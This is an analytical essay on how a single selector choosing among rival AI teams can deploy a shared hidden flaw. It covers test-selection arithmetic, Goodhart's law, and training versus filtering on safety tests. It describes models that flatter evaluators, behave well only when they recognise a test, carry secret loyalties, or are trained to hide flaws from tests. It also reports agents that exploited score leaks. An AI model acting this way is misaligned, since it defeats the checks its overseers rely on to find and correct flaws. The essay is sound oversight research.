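# One selector, several AI teams: how a single choice of model can pass on a shared blind spot

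## What does it mean for one selector to choose among rival AI teams?

A consolidated AI project is one organisation, under one leadership, that does all the frontier AI development of a country or group of countries. Frontier development means work on the most capable general-purpose models. Several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, now do that work in competition with each other. Some people want to merge it into a single body, because they think competition leaves too little room for safety or because they want to stay ahead of a foreign rival. They tend to compare that body to the Manhattan Project or to CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European states run together.

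Merging can leave one group of researchers building the only model, by the one method it believes in, with nobody working on an alternative if that method turns out to be wrong. A sensible director might therefore keep several teams inside the project, each with its own method, and pick the best result at the end. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, recommends something close to this, a separate team for each line of safety research, because nobody yet knows which line will yield results. Having rival teams each build a whole model extends this idea. How much protection this gives depends on who picks the best model and by what tests.

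### Four teams and one choice

In a hypothetical project, four teams each submit one model after a year for deployment, meaning real use inside or outside the project. These four are the *candidate models*. The teams use different methods, and the director hopes the models will make different mistakes. A model that learns from people's ratings will go wrong where the raters do. One that follows written principles will go wrong in cases the principles don't cover, and one trained on data filtered to remove dangerous material will still learn whatever the filter missed.

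The project's leaders now have to narrow four candidates to one. This is *down-selection*, a term from American defence procurement, where the air force may pay two firms for prototype aircraft and then buy only one of the designs. The leaders' *selection standard* is the whole set of tests, scores and judgements that decides which candidate wins. Here it consists of exams in science and programming, sessions in which hired attackers try to make the model misbehave, and a vote of the directors. No test lasts longer than two days. The *selector* is both the people who choose and the standard they use.

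| Team | Method | Flaw in its candidate | Do the tests detect it? | Exam score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Learns from people's ratings of its answers | Agrees with users who are wrong | Yes | 93 |
| B | Corrects its answers against written principles | Explains computer break-ins if the user presents the request as fiction | Yes | 86 |
| C | Trains on text without dangerous material | Drops the limits its users set, on jobs that last for weeks | No | 91 |
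| D | Trains alongside a second model that monitors it | None that matters | n/a | 88 |

The flaws in A and B are *visible flaws*, because the standard detects them. C has a *hidden flaw*, which is in the selector's *blind spot*, the class of flaws that the standard does not detect. The standard misses C's flaw because a two-day test cannot show what happens in the third week. The directors reject A, despite its exam score, and B. C and D both have clean records, so the directors take C, which beat D by three points.

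The tests ruled out A, which would have won on exam scores alone. The rivalry also helped, since one of the four methods produced a sound model, C. The project lost that benefit at the last step because nothing the directors could look at distinguished C from D in the respect that mattered. The scores are invented, and C would have won if it had scored 87. But it would have won because of its exam results, and the directors would still have known no more about the third week.

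### Why a single winner matters

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, and every running copy uses the same file. The copy that handles a hospital's bookings and the copy that writes software for a power company therefore share any flaws in C. Two nurses from the same school, by contrast, share only some of their bad habits.

The result can be *correlated failure*, in which systems fail together more often than they would if each failed independently. Copies that share a flaw don't necessarily fail at the same time. C's flaw appears only on long jobs, so an office that never assigns one will never encounter it. The danger is greatest when the trigger reaches many copies at once, such as a particular date, a widely installed software update, or wording that an attacker has published. If all four models had been in use, C's flaw would have spoiled only C's share of the work.

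### The argument, step by step

Nobody seems to have published the whole argument in one place. Its parts come from different literatures, and put together they run as follows.

1. The rival teams use different methods, so their candidates have different flaws.
2. One selector picks the model that the project deploys.
3. That selector has a blind spot.
4. Picking a model does not change it, and a hidden flaw does not count against a candidate, because the selector does not know about it.
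5. So any hidden flaw in the winning candidate goes into use, and into every copy.

The winner may happen to have no hidden flaw, as D had none. The argument is only that the contest between the teams does not remove such flaws.

Whether the teams differ is an empirical question, and they may not differ much, since they may hire from the same universities, read the same papers and train on much the same text. The argument holds even if they do not. If all four candidates had C's flaw, the directors would have no good choice, which is worse. The differences between the teams matter because they are the reason anyone expected rivalry to help.

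Whether a blind spot exists is also an empirical question, though few would dispute that one does, since no set of tests covers everything. How large it is and how dangerous its flaws are remain open questions. Having only one selector is a design choice, and the project could be designed differently.

The fourth step combines a truism, that choosing a finished model doesn't change it, with a factual claim about whether hidden flaws affect the choice. A hidden flaw might count against a candidate indirectly, if careless teams tend to produce both hidden and visible flaws and the tests eliminate their models for the visible ones. It might also count in a candidate's favour, if the model has learned to recognise tests and behave well during them. Only evidence about real models can settle which effect is larger.

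People who accept the argument can address the problem at different steps. They can move the final decision from the project's leaders to a separate *deployment authority*, a body that must consent before anyone uses a model. They can also adopt *dual-key release*, a rule that a model goes into use only if two separate parties approve. Both measures aim to shrink the blind spot by adding a second review. A *model portfolio*, the use of several different models at once instead of one winner, does not remove hidden flaws, but it limits how much work each one affects.

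### Hadshar and Davidson on centralising

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson consider the merger itself in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which compares one Western project with several. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most mental work. The piece comes from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of very advanced AI. Hadshar and Davidson call it a rough research note, and they reason from general considerations, without data or a formal model.

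Hadshar and Davidson first discuss racing. Separate developers have a motive to hurry and neglect safety. A merger would remove that motive, but they think the gain is smaller than it looks, because regulation could slow a race between companies without merging them, and teams within a single project could still race one another. They mention this last point only briefly, but it matters a good deal for the four-team project, because a director who sets up rival teams for the sake of variety may bring back the haste that the merger's supporters hoped to end. They add that competition between companies also has benefits. Competitors have reason to scrutinise each other's systems, to publish safety research to look responsible, and to build safer products where customers can tell the difference.

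Their main objection concerns power. With no Western competitor left, fewer people would have both the skill and the motive to expose malpractice. They apply this to secret loyalties, where a model covertly serves a particular person or group, and judge that a single project could probably install one undetected more easily than one company among several could. This is the part of their note most relevant to the problem of one selector, because a secret loyalty is a hidden flaw that somebody put there on purpose. A rival company may find what a developer's own tests missed, but in a merged project the rival team answers to the same directors as the developer. Team D could still look for faults in C's model, and a project that rewarded teams for finding faults in each other's candidates would have a smaller blind spot, though the directors would still decide which findings counted.

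Hadshar and Davidson reach no firm view on competition with China or the risk of theft. Pooling computing power might lengthen the American lead, which would leave more room to slow down later. But China might centralise in response, and a project that the government had justified as a way to beat China might be politically harder to pause. A single project might have fewer security systems to defend, but it would also give thieves a stronger motive.

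They think it is very unclear whether centralising would be good or bad. Their best guess is "probably net bad", because it would concentrate power, but they list several ways they could be wrong. Perhaps only a central project can keep its models from being stolen, or perhaps regulation will fail to restrain separate companies. They also think the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects. In one possible version they suggest, the central project would do only safety testing and pre-training (the first and largest stage of training), and would have to share models close to the frontier with several companies, which would adapt and sell them. That would spread market power but do less about shared flaws, since every company would start from the same project's models, and adapting a model may or may not remove flaws that the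 project's tests missed.

### Does any such project exist?

As of early December 2026, no government or company has disclosed a consolidated project, and no government appears to have announced a plan for one. A classified programme could still exist, since it would not show up in the news.

American policy currently assumes that AI companies will remain separate. On 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), officials met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to discuss the voluntary AI accord the companies had signed. The companies agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year to monitor the safety of their models, and each will aim to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance by 31 January 2027. The Genesis Mission is a programme for using AI in science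 rather than a national AI project, and it joins 15 federal agencies with industry and the national laboratories, according to The White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*. In June President Trump said that the government might take equity stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). Such stakes would leave the three firms under separate managements.

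*AI leaders beg* (Ya Libnan, 2026), a reprint of an Axios report, covers calls for rules that leaders of AI laboratories made on 30 November. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants Congress to consider mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a new model to build the next one. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI want shared limits on how capable the systems may become. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a British call for a global pact. None of them asked for a merger, and Axios counted no new laws in the eleven weeks since Amodei's first appeal.

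Even so, merging is still under discussion. In October The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reported on a talk Altman gave to his staff, and 龙's *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路”* gives a fuller account in Chinese. One of Altman's three paths would merge the main laboratories, or pool their output, in a body like CERN that supplies new models to the participating countries. He called it the "Demis plan", after a proposal Hassabis made about ten years ago. He leaned towards an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency, and said either path would need large-scale coordination between companies or governments. The Chinese account also mentions a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic hope to set up by early 2027, though they have not agreed whether it should run its own tests. If it did, and the three companies came to rely on those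 tests, they could share a blind spot without merging.

Calls for a state project have so far come from advisers and commentators. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, and in October 2026 the journalist Spencer Ackerman argued for public ownership in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*. Hadshar and Davidson had argued that centralisation is not inevitable. They wrote that rising costs favour fewer projects, but that a second one can still cover its costs if revenues are more than double the cost of training, and that a government can involve itself through contracts and partnerships. Two years on, events fit that view, though that is a short time to test it.

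The most detailed blueprint is Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, which includes a draft treaty modelled on Intelsat, the international satellite organisation. Member countries would ban frontier training outside the project, which would contract the work to one or more companies. The same body would decide which laboratory gets the contract and when to deploy a model, both by a two-thirds vote, so the United States, with 52 per cent, could not decide alone. This rule makes a bad choice harder to push through, but if all the voters read the same test results, it leaves the blind spot unchanged and the members still form one selector. The blueprint's author has since grown more hesitant about the whole idea, partly from a belief that ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to make AI systems behave as intended.

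On 2 December seven European countries, including France and Germany, launched something smaller, a non-profit laboratory called the European Future AI Initiative. It has more than a billion euros in promised money, computing time and engineering help, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*. Its management will choose the projects and divide the computing time among them, so several research teams will depend on one selector for their resources, though the laboratory will not take over anyone's frontier development.

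## How does a flaw the selector cannot see get into the winning model?

One of the teams has to build the flaw into its model, because choosing between finished models doesn't change them. But adding teams can lower, raise or leave unchanged the chance that a flawed model wins, depending on how the flaw affects the selector's choice.

### One flaw, three cases

Suppose each team's candidate independently has a 30 per cent chance of containing a particular flaw. The figure is arbitrary. A project with one team deploys that team's model, so its risk of deploying the flaw is also 30 per cent.

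If directors can see the flaw, they reject the candidates that have it, so they end up with the flaw only when every candidate has it. With four teams the probability of that is 0.3⁴ = 0.0081, or about 0.8 per cent, and with eight it is 0.3⁸, or under 0.01 per cent. Directors who could reject all the candidates and send the teams back to work would do better still.

Now suppose the flaw is hidden and unrelated to the score, like C's. Some teams may be likelier to win than others, but winning is no evidence about whether a model has the flaw. Say the four teams win with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and each team's model has a 0.3 chance of having the flaw. The chance that the winner has it is then 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.3. The winning probabilities always add up to 1, so the answer is 0.3 for any number of teams.

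In the worst case, a hidden flaw raises the score so much that any candidate with it beats any candidate without it. The winner is then free of the flaw only if every candidate is. With four teams, the probability of that is 0.7⁴ = 0.24, so the risk of choosing a flawed model is 76 per cent. With eight teams, the risk is 94 per cent. This project would have been safer with one team, because each extra team is another chance for the flaw to appear, and the directors pick a flawed candidate whenever there is one.

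Few hidden flaws will affect the result that reliably. In a milder case, a flawed candidate is twice as likely to win as each clean one. If one of the four candidates has the flaw, it wins with probability 2/5. If two have it, the probability that one of them wins is 4/6, and if three have it, 6/7. Weighting these by how often each mix occurs gives a 41 per cent chance that the winner has the flaw. If the flaw instead makes a candidate half as likely to win as each clean one, the chance is 20 per cent.

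| Effect of the flaw on the choice | One team | Four teams | Eight teams |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Visible, and the directors reject it if they can | 30% | 0.8% | under 0.01% |
| Hidden, and makes a candidate half as likely to win as each clean one | 30% | 20% | 19% |
| Hidden, with no effect on the score | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Hidden, and makes a candidate twice as likely to win as each clean one | 30% | 41% | 44% |
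| Hidden, and always beats a clean candidate | 30% | 76% | 94% |

In the two milder cases, the risk soon levels off at about 18 and 46 per cent as more teams compete. If a hidden flaw always made a candidate lose, the figures would be the same as for a visible flaw, but the directors would never learn that they had avoided it.

### Hidden flaws that raise the score

The most likely example is a model that pleases whoever evaluates it. In the four-team project, tests showed that A tended to agree with mistaken users. If the directors had relied on people's ratings instead, they would have missed this tendency and might have scored A higher for it.

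In two experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated the answers of a sycophantic model, one that affirmed whatever they already believed, about 9 per cent higher in quality than those of a model that did not, and they trusted it more. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one model four sets of instructions and had about 400 people either discuss policy questions with it or get its comments on emails they had written. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the version instructed to put accuracy first was right 82 per cent of the time, against 60 per cent for the model with no special instructions. The participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying.

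The push towards agreeable models has limits. Naveed and Fain also tested two openly sycophantic versions, and neither earned better ratings than the model with no special instructions, which already agreed with users a good deal. The effect is also weak in the preference data that developers collect by asking people to choose the better of two answers, much weaker than in the bottom row of the table. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that in three such datasets the preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the largest margins often came where agreeing was appropriate.

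A model might also behave well only when it recognises a test. Such a model scores better than an equally flawed one that does not recognise tests, but no better than a sound model, since both have clean records. The exception is when behaving well lowers scores elsewhere. Recognising tests therefore mostly hides a flaw that would otherwise be visible, and with four teams this raises the risk from 0.8 per cent back to 30 per cent.

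The evidence that models behave better when they suspect a test is mixed. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that OpenAI, working with the testing group Apollo Research, and Anthropic saw more misbehaviour when they suppressed a model's awareness that it was in a test. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control simulated robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 per cent of the hazardous runs in which its written reasoning showed suspicion of a test, and in 39 per cent of the others. But suspicion did not change behaviour consistently. In one run a model reasoned that refusing might be correct, guessed that the test was designed for it to pour a liquid anyway, and poured. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that models behave much the same whether or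 not they say they are in a test. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model can even behave worse in a test because it has worked out that nothing in a simulation has consequences. Behaving worse would lower the model's score.

### Hidden flaws that lower the score or leave it alone

Competition helps when the cause of the hidden flaw also lowers the candidate's score. A model that never checks its assumptions might ruin a three-week job and also do badly in a two-hour exam, so the directors would reject it for its exam result without knowing how it handles long jobs. *LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests how safely models carry out long tasks on a computer, found a similar pattern. Models that were better at following instructions were generally safer, especially among those that companies sell without releasing the underlying files. They were still not reliably safe, and the figures exclude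 runs without a clear verdict.

Other tests find almost no connection between a model's quality and its safety. *PropensityBench* (2025) compared models' safety scores with their ratings on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, and found a correlation of about 0.10, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Gemini 2.5 Pro was near the top for quality and among the worst for safety, while Claude 4 Sonnet also had a high rating and was much safer. Models with similar scores can behave differently even when one team builds them by the same method. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) cites earlier studies of models that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. Those models reached nearly the same accuracy but diverged on unfamiliar inputs.

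*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that correlations between models' test results can depend heavily on which models are included. It compared models' scores on knowledge exams with their conduct in fictional scenarios that tempted them to blackmail someone or leak secrets. Among 21 models, those with higher exam scores tended to behave worse, with a correlation of −0.44. Among 40 models the correlation shrank to −0.16, and its sign differed from one company to another. An apparent trade-off between two safety tests was strong among seven models (−0.64) but absent among 18 (+0.02).

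Directors with four candidates therefore cannot learn from their own contest which row of the table a given flaw belongs in. They would have to rely on wider studies, but those compare products from different companies, which may not resemble rival teams inside one project. From the evidence, I think most hidden flaws lie near the middle of the table, and a few that please evaluators lie somewhat below it.

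### When quality is a matter of degree

So far a candidate either has the flaw or does not, but models also differ by degrees, and a high score can be partly luck. Suppose that a candidate's score is its true quality, meaning how well it would do in real use, plus an error. Nobody can measure quality directly. The error is everything that makes the score differ from quality, including an easy set of questions or a hidden flaw that did not lower the model's test score. Assume that quality and error vary independently of each other across candidates, and that each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

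Variances add, so the scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2. The highest of four draws from a bell curve is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's expected lead over the average candidate is 1.03 × √2, or about 1.46. Half of the variance in the scores comes from error, so half of that lead, 0.73, is error.

The other 0.73 is a real gain in quality, though a selector who could see true quality would have gained 1.03. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives the general formula. The lead is the standard deviation of the scores times a number that depends on how many candidates there are, and the share of the lead that is error equals the share of the variance in scores that is error. If better tests cut the variance of the error to a quarter of its original value, the lead falls to 1.15, of which only 0.23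 is error.

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, a paper about business decisions. They showed that someone who always picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if every estimate is right on average. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces their figures for options that are equally good. The chosen option falls short of its estimate by an average of 0.85 standard deviations with three options, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten.

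The proof is short. Call the option with the highest estimate the pick, and the option with the highest true value the best.

- The pick's estimate minus the pick's true value is at least the pick's estimate minus the best's true value, because no option is truly worth more than the best.
- That in turn is at least the best's estimate minus the best's true value, because no option has a higher estimate than the pick.
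- The last difference averages zero if the estimates are right on average. So the first averages zero or more.

The disappointment is largest when the options are close in true value, as rival teams with similar staff and equal computing power might be. It shrinks as the options move further apart, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. For three options one standard deviation apart, they originally reported 0.22, which they later corrected to 0.54 (Smith and Winkler, 2007).

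Their remedy is to pull each estimate towards what one would have expected beforehand. In the four-team example, that means halving the winner's lead. This gives the directors a more accurate idea of what they have bought, but if all the scores are equally noisy, the ranking does not change and the same model wins. Ben-Haim adds the practical objection that somebody has to supply the prior expectations.

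Testing on more questions, or on fresh ones, reduces errors caused by luck, but it won't expose C's flaw unless the new tests also run for longer. In Hu and Tang's experiments, small language models rewrote their own instructions, four versions at a time, and kept whichever version did best on a fixed set of questions. With 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on held-out questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Scoring the start and end versions on 64 fresh questions removed the bias on average, though a single estimate was still off by about 6 points.

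### How much can competition inflate the winner's score?

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, a preprint from August, put a ceiling on the effect. They study panels of AI judges that score several answers to a question and keep the highest scorer, but the mathematics carries over to any set of scored candidates that meets its assumptions. With K candidates,

expected overstatement ≤ b + √(2v ln K)

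The overstatement is the winner's score minus its true quality. The term b is the average error across all candidates, v measures how widely the errors spread around that average, and ln is the natural logarithm.

The winner's error cannot exceed the largest of the K errors, so it is enough to bound the largest. For any λ > 0, e^(λ × largest error) is at most the sum of e^(λ × error) over all K errors. If the errors are light-tailed, each term averages at most e^(λ²v/2). Taking logarithms shows that the largest error is at most (ln K)/λ + λv/2 on average, and choosing λ to minimize this bound gives √(2v ln K).

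The ceiling rises very slowly as K grows. With v = 1 and b = 0, it is 1.67 for four candidates and 2.04 for eight, and it takes 256 candidates to double the figure for four. The ceiling is also loose for small contests. In the bell-curve example, the actual overstatement was 0.73. Afrin and Shihab simulated 120 settings and never saw an overstatement above 56 per cent of the ceiling. But K should count every version that anyone compared on the same standard. If each of four teams scores 50 versions of its model on the directors' tests and submits the best, K is 200 and the ceiling is 3.26.

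Errors are light-tailed, or sub-Gaussian, if large ones are about as rare as under a bell curve, or rarer. They must also average zero after b is subtracted. The candidates need not be independent, so the teams can have read the same papers.

The ceiling limits only what competition adds. A blind spot that raises every candidate's score equally goes into b, which can be any size. Afrin and Shihab also prove that the judges' scores alone cannot reveal an error all the judges share, because slightly more shared error and slightly less true quality would produce the same scores. Adding judges reduces only the errors they do not share.

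The ceiling is almost uninformative for a rare, serious flaw. Suppose a hidden flaw lowers quality by ten units, ordinary differences between candidates are about one unit, and 30 per cent of candidates have the flaw. Then b is 3 and v can be as high as 25, so the ceiling for four candidates can reach 3 + √(2 × 25 × ln 4), or about 11.3, more than the flaw's full ten-unit effect. From the three-case arithmetic, the true overstatement is 3 if the flaw does not affect the score and 7.6 if a flawed candidate wins whenever there is one.

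The light-tail assumption matters because of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the harm depends on how common very large errors are. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, then studied errors that can depend on quality. When error and quality both follow bell curves and quality varies more than error, demanding a higher score still raises quality. When very large errors are fairly common and tend to go with poor quality, demanding ever higher scores pushes expected quality towards its minimum.

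A model that games the scoring could have a flaw the selector cannot see. In R-Judge, one of the benchmarks Wang and colleagues examined, a model reads records of what AI agents did and judges whether each was unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" scores 0.69 on the benchmark's main measure, higher than five of the 21 real models they tested.

### What the model leaves out

The three-case arithmetic assumes that the teams' flaws are independent. If half of each team's 30 per cent risk instead comes from a shared source, such as common training data, every candidate has the flaw with probability 0.15. With four teams, the risk from a visible flaw then rises from 0.8 to about 15 per cent, and adding more teams hardly reduces it. The risk from a flaw that always wins falls from 76 to about 61 per cent. Shared flaws thus weaken both the protection and the harm that come from competition,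 and if the teams' flaws coincided completely, every row of the table would be 30 per cent.

It also assumes a fixed test that the teams do not train against. Real teams would learn what the directors look for. A team whose model fails may remove the flaw, or may train the model until the test no longer detects it, and the directors would see the same clean result either way. Afrin and Shihab's ceiling still holds when teams adjust their candidates after seeing earlier scores, but only if the errors stay centred and light-tailed however much the teams have learned. They say it does not cover training that breaks this condition.

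Finally, the model assumes that the selector never learns. Real directors might hear complaints about the third week, trace them to C's model and add a month-long test. That test would reveal the flaw in the next round, and with four independent teams the risk that the winning model has it would fall from 30 per cent to 0.8 per cent. This works only if somebody notices the failure while it is still small, because every copy in use already has the flaw. It does not work for a flaw that gives no sign until it matters, such as a secret loyalty that waits for a particular event.

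## Does choosing by a single test still make a safe model more likely?

Choosing by a single test still makes a safe model more likely if the test detects some of the flaws that matter and the teams do not shape their models to pass it. Selection does not reduce the flaws the test misses, but it rejects models with flaws the test detects. A decent test can therefore make the winner much safer than a model picked at random, which is the best argument for a single selector.

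### A test that is right nine times in ten

AI safety researchers debated a numerical argument about this online in 2025. In its example, a project has a long list of ideas for training a model, but only 10 per cent of them produce an *aligned* model, meaning one that reliably does what its developers intend. The project trains a model with an idea picked at random, then runs a test that 90 per cent of aligned models pass and 90 per cent of misaligned ones fail. If the model fails, the project discards it and tries another idea.

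Of every 1,000 models, 100 are aligned and 900 are not. Ninety of the aligned models pass, and so do 90 of the others, so a model that passes has a 50 per cent chance of being aligned. Without the test the chance was 10 per cent. Bayes' rule gives the same answer in odds:

odds after a pass = odds before × (pass rate of aligned models ÷ pass rate of misaligned models) = 1/9 × 9 = 1

Since 180 models in 1,000 pass, the project needs about 5.6 attempts on average.

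The 90 misaligned models that pass are the ones with hidden flaws. The test removes none of them, and they make up 9 per cent of all the models and half of those that pass. The directors still gain, because the test removes 810 other misaligned models.

Rival teams let the project make several attempts at once. If four teams use four ideas from the list, at least one candidate passes with probability 1 − 0.82⁴, or 55 per cent. If none passes, the directors have to send the teams back to work. If they would instead deploy a failed candidate, which has about a 1 per cent chance of being aligned, the project's overall chance of deploying an aligned model falls from 50 per cent to 28. A project with one team and no time for a second attempt stays at 10 per cent however good its test is.

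| Ideas that yield an aligned model | Aligned models that pass | Misaligned models that pass | Chance that a passing model is aligned | Average attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 90% | 10% | 79% | 2.9 |
| 10% | 90% | 10% | 50% | 5.6 |
| 10% | 60% | 30% | 18% | 3.0 |
| 1% | 90% | 10% | 8% | 9.3 |
| 1% | 60% | 30% | 2% | 3.3 |

Supporters of the argument concede that testing barely helps if good ideas are very rare and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, as in the bottom row. The weak test also passes a model sooner than the strong one does, so a project with a weak test would seem to be making faster progress.

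### If the ideas fail together

The arithmetic assumes that each idea works or fails independently of the others. Critics doubt this because the ideas come from people who read and talk to one another. The ideas may also work or fail together because many will work if alignment turns out to be easy, and almost none will if it turns out to be hard.

In the extreme case, there is a 10 per cent chance that every idea works and a 90 per cent chance that none does. A project that keeps trying until a model passes will eventually get one either way, so its overall chance of ending up with an aligned model stays at 10 per cent. But that chance depends on how many models failed first. It is 50 per cent if the first model passes, 10 per cent if the second is the first to pass, and about 1 per cent if the third is.

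With four teams, the directors can learn from how many candidates pass. If three pass, each has a 90 per cent chance of being aligned. If two pass, the chance is 10 per cent. If only one passes, it is about 0.1 per cent, so the only model left to choose is almost certainly a misaligned one that passed by luck.

The real situation is presumably somewhere between separate draws and this extreme. Supporters of the argument accept the point about correlation, but reply that even if alignment is easy, some ideas will fail and a test will help remove them.

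There are reasons to expect a good deal of correlation. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that when AI systems research how to align their successors, the results could look compelling but contain critical errors that nobody has noticed, leaving the developers wrongly confident. The paper argues that such errors need not cancel out, because the AI systems doing the research share training data and methods, and the human researchers share biases.

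Two experiments with AI agents measured how quickly research teams converge on the same methods. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set groups of five agents to work on one flaw at a time in small language models. The agents proposed training methods, saw how the resulting models scored on safety tests, and tried again for up to 48 hours. For sycophancy, 98 per cent of proposals used the same basic approach, as did 95 per cent for power-seeking. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the dominant literature. When they gave five agents five different human ideas to start from, the extra variety was gone within about 20 proposals.

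Wen, Qiu and colleagues got a more hopeful result in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. Their nine agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. Agents without assigned directions soon converged on a few approaches, such as having the model learn from its own answers, but agents that each started with a different direction stayed varied and made faster progress. In both experiments the agents could read each other's findings. Rival teams in a project might keep their findings secret, which should slow convergence, but they would still start from the same published work.

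### Filtering and training

In the argument so far, the project only *filters*. It draws models until one passes the test and leaves each model unchanged. This avoids the problem described by Goodhart's law, that aiming at a test spoils it. The chance that the chosen model is aligned is the same as for any model that passes, which is 50 per cent. If the project instead *trains* on the test, changing a model until it passes, that chance may be only the 10 per cent it started with.

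If a landlord who wants tidy tenants visited applicants unannounced, he would learn a good deal from finding a flat clean. If he applied the same standard after giving a week's notice, he would learn almost nothing, because almost every flat would be clean.

Training adjusts the numbers in a model's file in many small steps, each of which lowers a score called the loss. A team can add a penalty to the loss whenever the model fails the test. The argument assumes that small changes to the numbers would turn any misaligned model that fails into a misaligned model that passes. If so, training probably makes those changes, and the model stays misaligned but the test no longer detects it. The 50 per cent figure for filtering follows from the assumptions by arithmetic, while the 10 per cent figure for training is a guess about which route the small steps take.

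### When training on the test is better

Other researchers reply that training on a test can be the better choice. The odds that a passing model is aligned equal the odds before the test multiplied by the ratio of the aligned models' pass rate to the misaligned models' pass rate. Training on the test usually lowers that ratio, but it can also make more of the models aligned. If the second effect is larger, a passing model is more likely to be aligned than it would have been without the training.

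In the example, 810 of the 1,000 models are misaligned and fail. Suppose the project reworks every failed model until it passes, and that a share *r* of the misaligned ones lose their flaw while the rest only hide it. All 1,000 models now pass, and 100 + 810*r* of them are aligned. Filtering gave a 50 per cent chance of an aligned model, and reworking gives the same chance when *r* is 0.49. So training on the test does at least as well as filtering if about half or more of the repairs are genuine. It also needs only one model instead of an average of 5.6, which matters if each costs billions to train.

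According to this reply, *r* depends on the test and on when in training a team uses it. Training on a test early, while the model is too weak to deceive anyone, may instil lasting good habits, but later the model may learn to fake the right behaviour. Some tests can even make things worse. If a team penalises a model for admitting mistakes, it will penalise an honest model with small faults more than a dishonest one that never admits any, so passing the test would be evidence that the model is unsafe.

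The reply works less well for rival teams, because it assumes a single developer who wants an aligned model and weighs one effect against the other. A rival team wants to win, and hiding a flaw helps it win as much as removing the flaw does. If the directors' test is the team's only way of detecting a flaw, neither the team nor the directors can tell which it has done.

Two of the reply's points do apply to a project with four teams. Four candidates are fewer than the 5.6 attempts that filtering needs on average, so a project that cannot run another round has a good reason to let teams repair their models. The reply also recommends training some models only to find out which ideas are bad and should be dropped, instead of discarding failed models one at a time. A four-team project could do this well because four ideas go through the same test.

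### How a contest turns into training

A project can go from filtering to training without anyone deciding to. Some developers train models without penalizing their written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), so that it stays useful as evidence of what a model is up to. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes repeated failures to do this. Redwood Research thinks the main consequence so far is somewhat weaker grounds for trusting the reasoning of models that are not very dangerous anyway, but it warns that the same mistake will matter much more as models improve. Those failures were accidental, but rival teams would also have a motive to go from filtering to training.

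The teams first learn the standard from directors, who have to tell them something about what they want, and learn the rest from staff who change jobs. Keeping the questions secret stops a team from memorising the answers, but the team can still train for the kind of question it expects. Chen and colleagues told their agents which benchmarks they would use but never showed them a question. When they scored a group of agents on only one benchmark, the group's methods still fitted that benchmark and little else.

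The teams also see their scores. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) calls repeated reporting of scores on a fixed test a slow leak of information. It gives the example of ARC Prize, a reasoning contest that by 2024 had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 secret tasks. A team can exploit the leak by submitting its answers twice with only one answer changed, since the version that scores higher has that answer right. Some of Wen and colleagues' agents worked out this method themselves and used it on the five questions they were least sure of.

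Directors can slow the leak by reporting less. *The Ladder* (2015) describes how Kaggle, a website that runs machine-learning competitions, limits how often contestants can submit and rounds their scores. We can estimate how much this could help from the ceiling that Afrin and Shihab proved for the winner's overstatement. If a team gets ten scores, each with 100 possible values, it might see any of 100¹⁰ sequences of feedback, and each could lead it to a different final model. With that many possible models, and errors that vary by about one unit, the ceiling is √(2 ln 100¹⁰), or 9.6 units. If the directors report only pass or fail, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences and the ceiling falls to 3.7 units. The ceiling covers only luck with the particular questions, and a flaw that no question tests goes unnoticed with either kind of report.

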